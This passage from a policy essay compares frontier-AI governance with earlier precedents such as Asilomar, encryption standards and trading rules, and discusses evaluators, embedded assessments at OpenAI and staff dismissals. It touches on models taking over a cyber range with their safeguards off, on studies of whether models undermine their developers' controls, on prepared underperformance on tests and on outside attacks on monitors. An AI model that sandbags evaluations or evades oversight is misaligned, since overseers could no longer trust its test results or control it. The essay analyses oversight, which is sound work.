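Her substitutes also depend on outsiders seeing the problem and on someone having to respond. Users could see Beacon on their screens. Only specialists could see the flaw in the random-number generator, and NIST did not advise against using the generator until six years after they announced the flaw. When a company uses a model internally before releasing it, customers and journalists cannot observe it.

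Kreps also points out that AI has no "firebreak", a clear line that everyone can see a country cross, like the one between conventional and nuclear weapons. Legislators have tried to draw such a line with the computing thresholds in the new laws, but some of the best models already fall below them.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

People who want AI developers to restrain themselves usually cite the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, held an invitation-only meeting at the same site, which produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. In March 2023 the institute called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*, but development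 seemed to speed up instead. One signatory, Elon Musk, started his own AI company.

The 1974 pause, by contrast, held. It asked for much less, covering two kinds of experiment in a field with no products to sell. According to Quartz, Paul Berg, who led the pause, later said it also held because most recombinant DNA researchers worked in public institutions and could meet and speak freely, while most AI scientists work for private companies. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes the result as a collective action problem, in which no company wants to slow down unless they all do. By then some of the AI industry's leaders were asking for a slowdown.

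Others think Asilomar was a poor model from the start. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) argues that it lets a technology's developers decide which questions count while the public waits to be told, and that the AI version also strengthened industry's control over regulation. Some of the original organisers came to share part of this view. At a reunion in 2000, participants agreed that the model no longer suited even biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. In 2015 Berg helped organise a similar meeting on editing human embryos, with ethicists and lawyers present, but three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited human embryos.

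Critics of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA are right about the meeting itself but less right about what followed. It has become a "mythical sort of event", a phrase Michigan Public (2025) quoted on the conference's fiftieth anniversary. The legend leaves out NIH, which turned the scientists' statement into binding grant conditions and kept revising them, later with non-biologists on its committee. The 2017 Asilomar AI principles had no funder to enforce them, and nobody had a duty to revise them.

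### How frontier AI differs from the four cases

A few companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier AI. Lindsey cites a 2023 article according to which five private firms did the vast majority of AI model development. In the 1970s a university biologist could repeat a colleague's experiment with the same strain of *E. coli*, and in the 1990s any cryptographer could attack a published cipher. Outsiders can test a released AI model by using it, but they cannot see its training data or try the stronger models a company keeps for itself. High-frequency trading is the most similar of the four cases, though regulators there could at least demand records of every order.

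NIH could punish Martin Cline because he needed its money. Companies build the leading AI models with private capital, so a rule attached to research grants would bind universities but miss the firms with the most powerful systems.

AI's capabilities also change within months, so a test of one model may reveal little about its successor. In April 2026 a model beat the small, weakly defended test network of the UK government's AI Security Institute for the first time. By December two models had beaten the institute's hardest network. In contrast, biologists studied the same *E. coli* strain, K-12, from 1973 to 1981, and each reassuring result still applied the next year.

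In the worked example of delegation, the expert wants rules 3 units too lax. If the statute sets the best floor, the legislature's loss is 21 while the expert is ignorant and 6 once the expert is informed, compared with 12 under a fixed rule. Suppose each new generation of models changes the right answer completely, so the expert has to start learning again. Delegation then beats the fixed rule only if learning takes less than 40% of a generation, or about ten weeks if a new generation arrives every six months.

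In reality some knowledge carries over, which allows more time. Removing the expert's bias would help more, because an unbiased expert never does worse than the fixed rule, no matter how slowly they learn.

Finally, the Falmouth workshop of 1977 made recombinant DNA look less dangerous, but further study may not do the same for AI. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, reports that experts' estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity run from 1 to 50 percent. He compares the warnings to those about "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make dangerous germs more dangerous in order to study them, and asks whether the AI warnings are overblown. They may be, but in 2026 each round of testing found AI more capable of cyberattacks than the round before. Encryption is a better precedent here, because computers kept getting better at breaking old ciphers and rule-makers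 had to plan to replace them.

### Where independent knowledge comes from now

Governments have started to build their own expertise. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Both OpenAI models took over this one, unaided, in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models extra access at the start. The test is therefore stronger evidence of the models' capabilities than of what a criminal could do with the public versions against an alert company. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's own rating of both models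 as "Critical" for cyber risk. In the older cases, legislators rarely had a public body that checked a company's claims with its own specialists.

Non-profit evaluators also assess frontier AI companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole rather than a particular release, so its method can cover models that are unreleased or below a legal threshold. METR could publish private facts only with the companies' approval.

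OpenAI has tried to define this role itself. In September it set out four areas for outside assessors to test and seven principles for them to follow, including giving it time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often allow such a delay. But a company that chooses what assessors test can keep them away from its most serious problems.

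Two months later, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced that staff from four organisations would work inside it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their developers' controls. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the organisation says it will review the company's own alignment tests for six weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the main terms:

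- METR sets its own priorities, within agreed limits, while it examines OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.
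- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that. Mowshowitz agrees, but welcomes the pilot because nobody had forced the company to do it. Its voluntary basis is also a weakness, because OpenAI's assessors depend on agreements that the company can decline to renew. When Congress ordered the encryption study of 1993, the law required NSA to cooperate fully.

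### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI called it a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

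The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that OpenAI's internal and external statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

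Outsiders cannot settle which account is right without seeing the investigation. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and an employee could break a reasonable rule while doing useful work. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dispute may make others more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Staff at a nuclear plant or an airline can point to a statute when they answer an inspector's questions, while OpenAI's employees had only company policy.

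### What each durable arrangement would need

| Arrangement | What it relied on | What would have to be true for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Grant conditions (NIH Guidelines) | Scientists needed the money | Governments supply something the leading companies cannot do without, such as large contracts |
| General duty with detailed regulations (British laboratories) | Inspectors could enter any workplace and had a standard to apply | The duty covers models in training and internal use, and specialists can say which precautions are enough |
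| Open contest (AES) | Rivals gained by breaking published designs | Companies publish their safety methods, and attackers can test them before anyone relies on them |
| Duties in the statute, figures elsewhere (EU trading rules) | Regulators could count orders and trades | Officials find something countable that tracks danger, and can change the figure within months |
| Regular expiry (digital-lock exemptions) | Users could document the harm themselves | The cycle is much shorter than three years, and outsiders have enough access to gather evidence |
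| Safe harbour (copyright) | A service could easily prove that it had followed the steps | The steps reduce the danger, and a named body has a duty to update them |

The contest is probably the hardest of these to copy in full. NIST could spend almost five years choosing a cipher because the old one remained usable in the meantime, and publishing the winner did not weaken it. Publishing a frontier model would make its abilities available to everyone, including attackers. Companies could still open up part of the system, such as a monitor meant to catch misbehaving agents, and pay outsiders to defeat it.

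The European Union already separates duties from figures with its computing threshold, so this lesson looks easier to carry over. But the threshold measures the computing that goes into a model, much as the half-second rule measured time, while the danger comes from what the model produces. Test results like those from the UK institute would be a better basis for a figure, if developers could not prepare a model to do badly on the tests.

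The safe harbour in US copyright law left technical measures for the industries to agree on, and they have agreed on none. If a law protected AI developers who followed "industry best practice", the industry might likewise never agree on what that practice was. The protection could still last for decades, as Section 230's has.

Lindsey suggests borrowing from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose resident inspectors have offices at nuclear plants but report to regional administrators elsewhere. Doing the same for AI would give officials daily contact with the people who know the technology, and the SAFE AI draft in Congress includes a similar idea. This approach needs a supply of inspectors who understand frontier models and will not leave for the industry the way the Dutch regulator's expert on high-frequency trading did. Lindsey doubts that ordinary cooling-off periods are enough when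 so few firms employ the experts.

The National Transportation Safety Board has legal power to investigate a crash without the airline's consent, but METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI asked it to.
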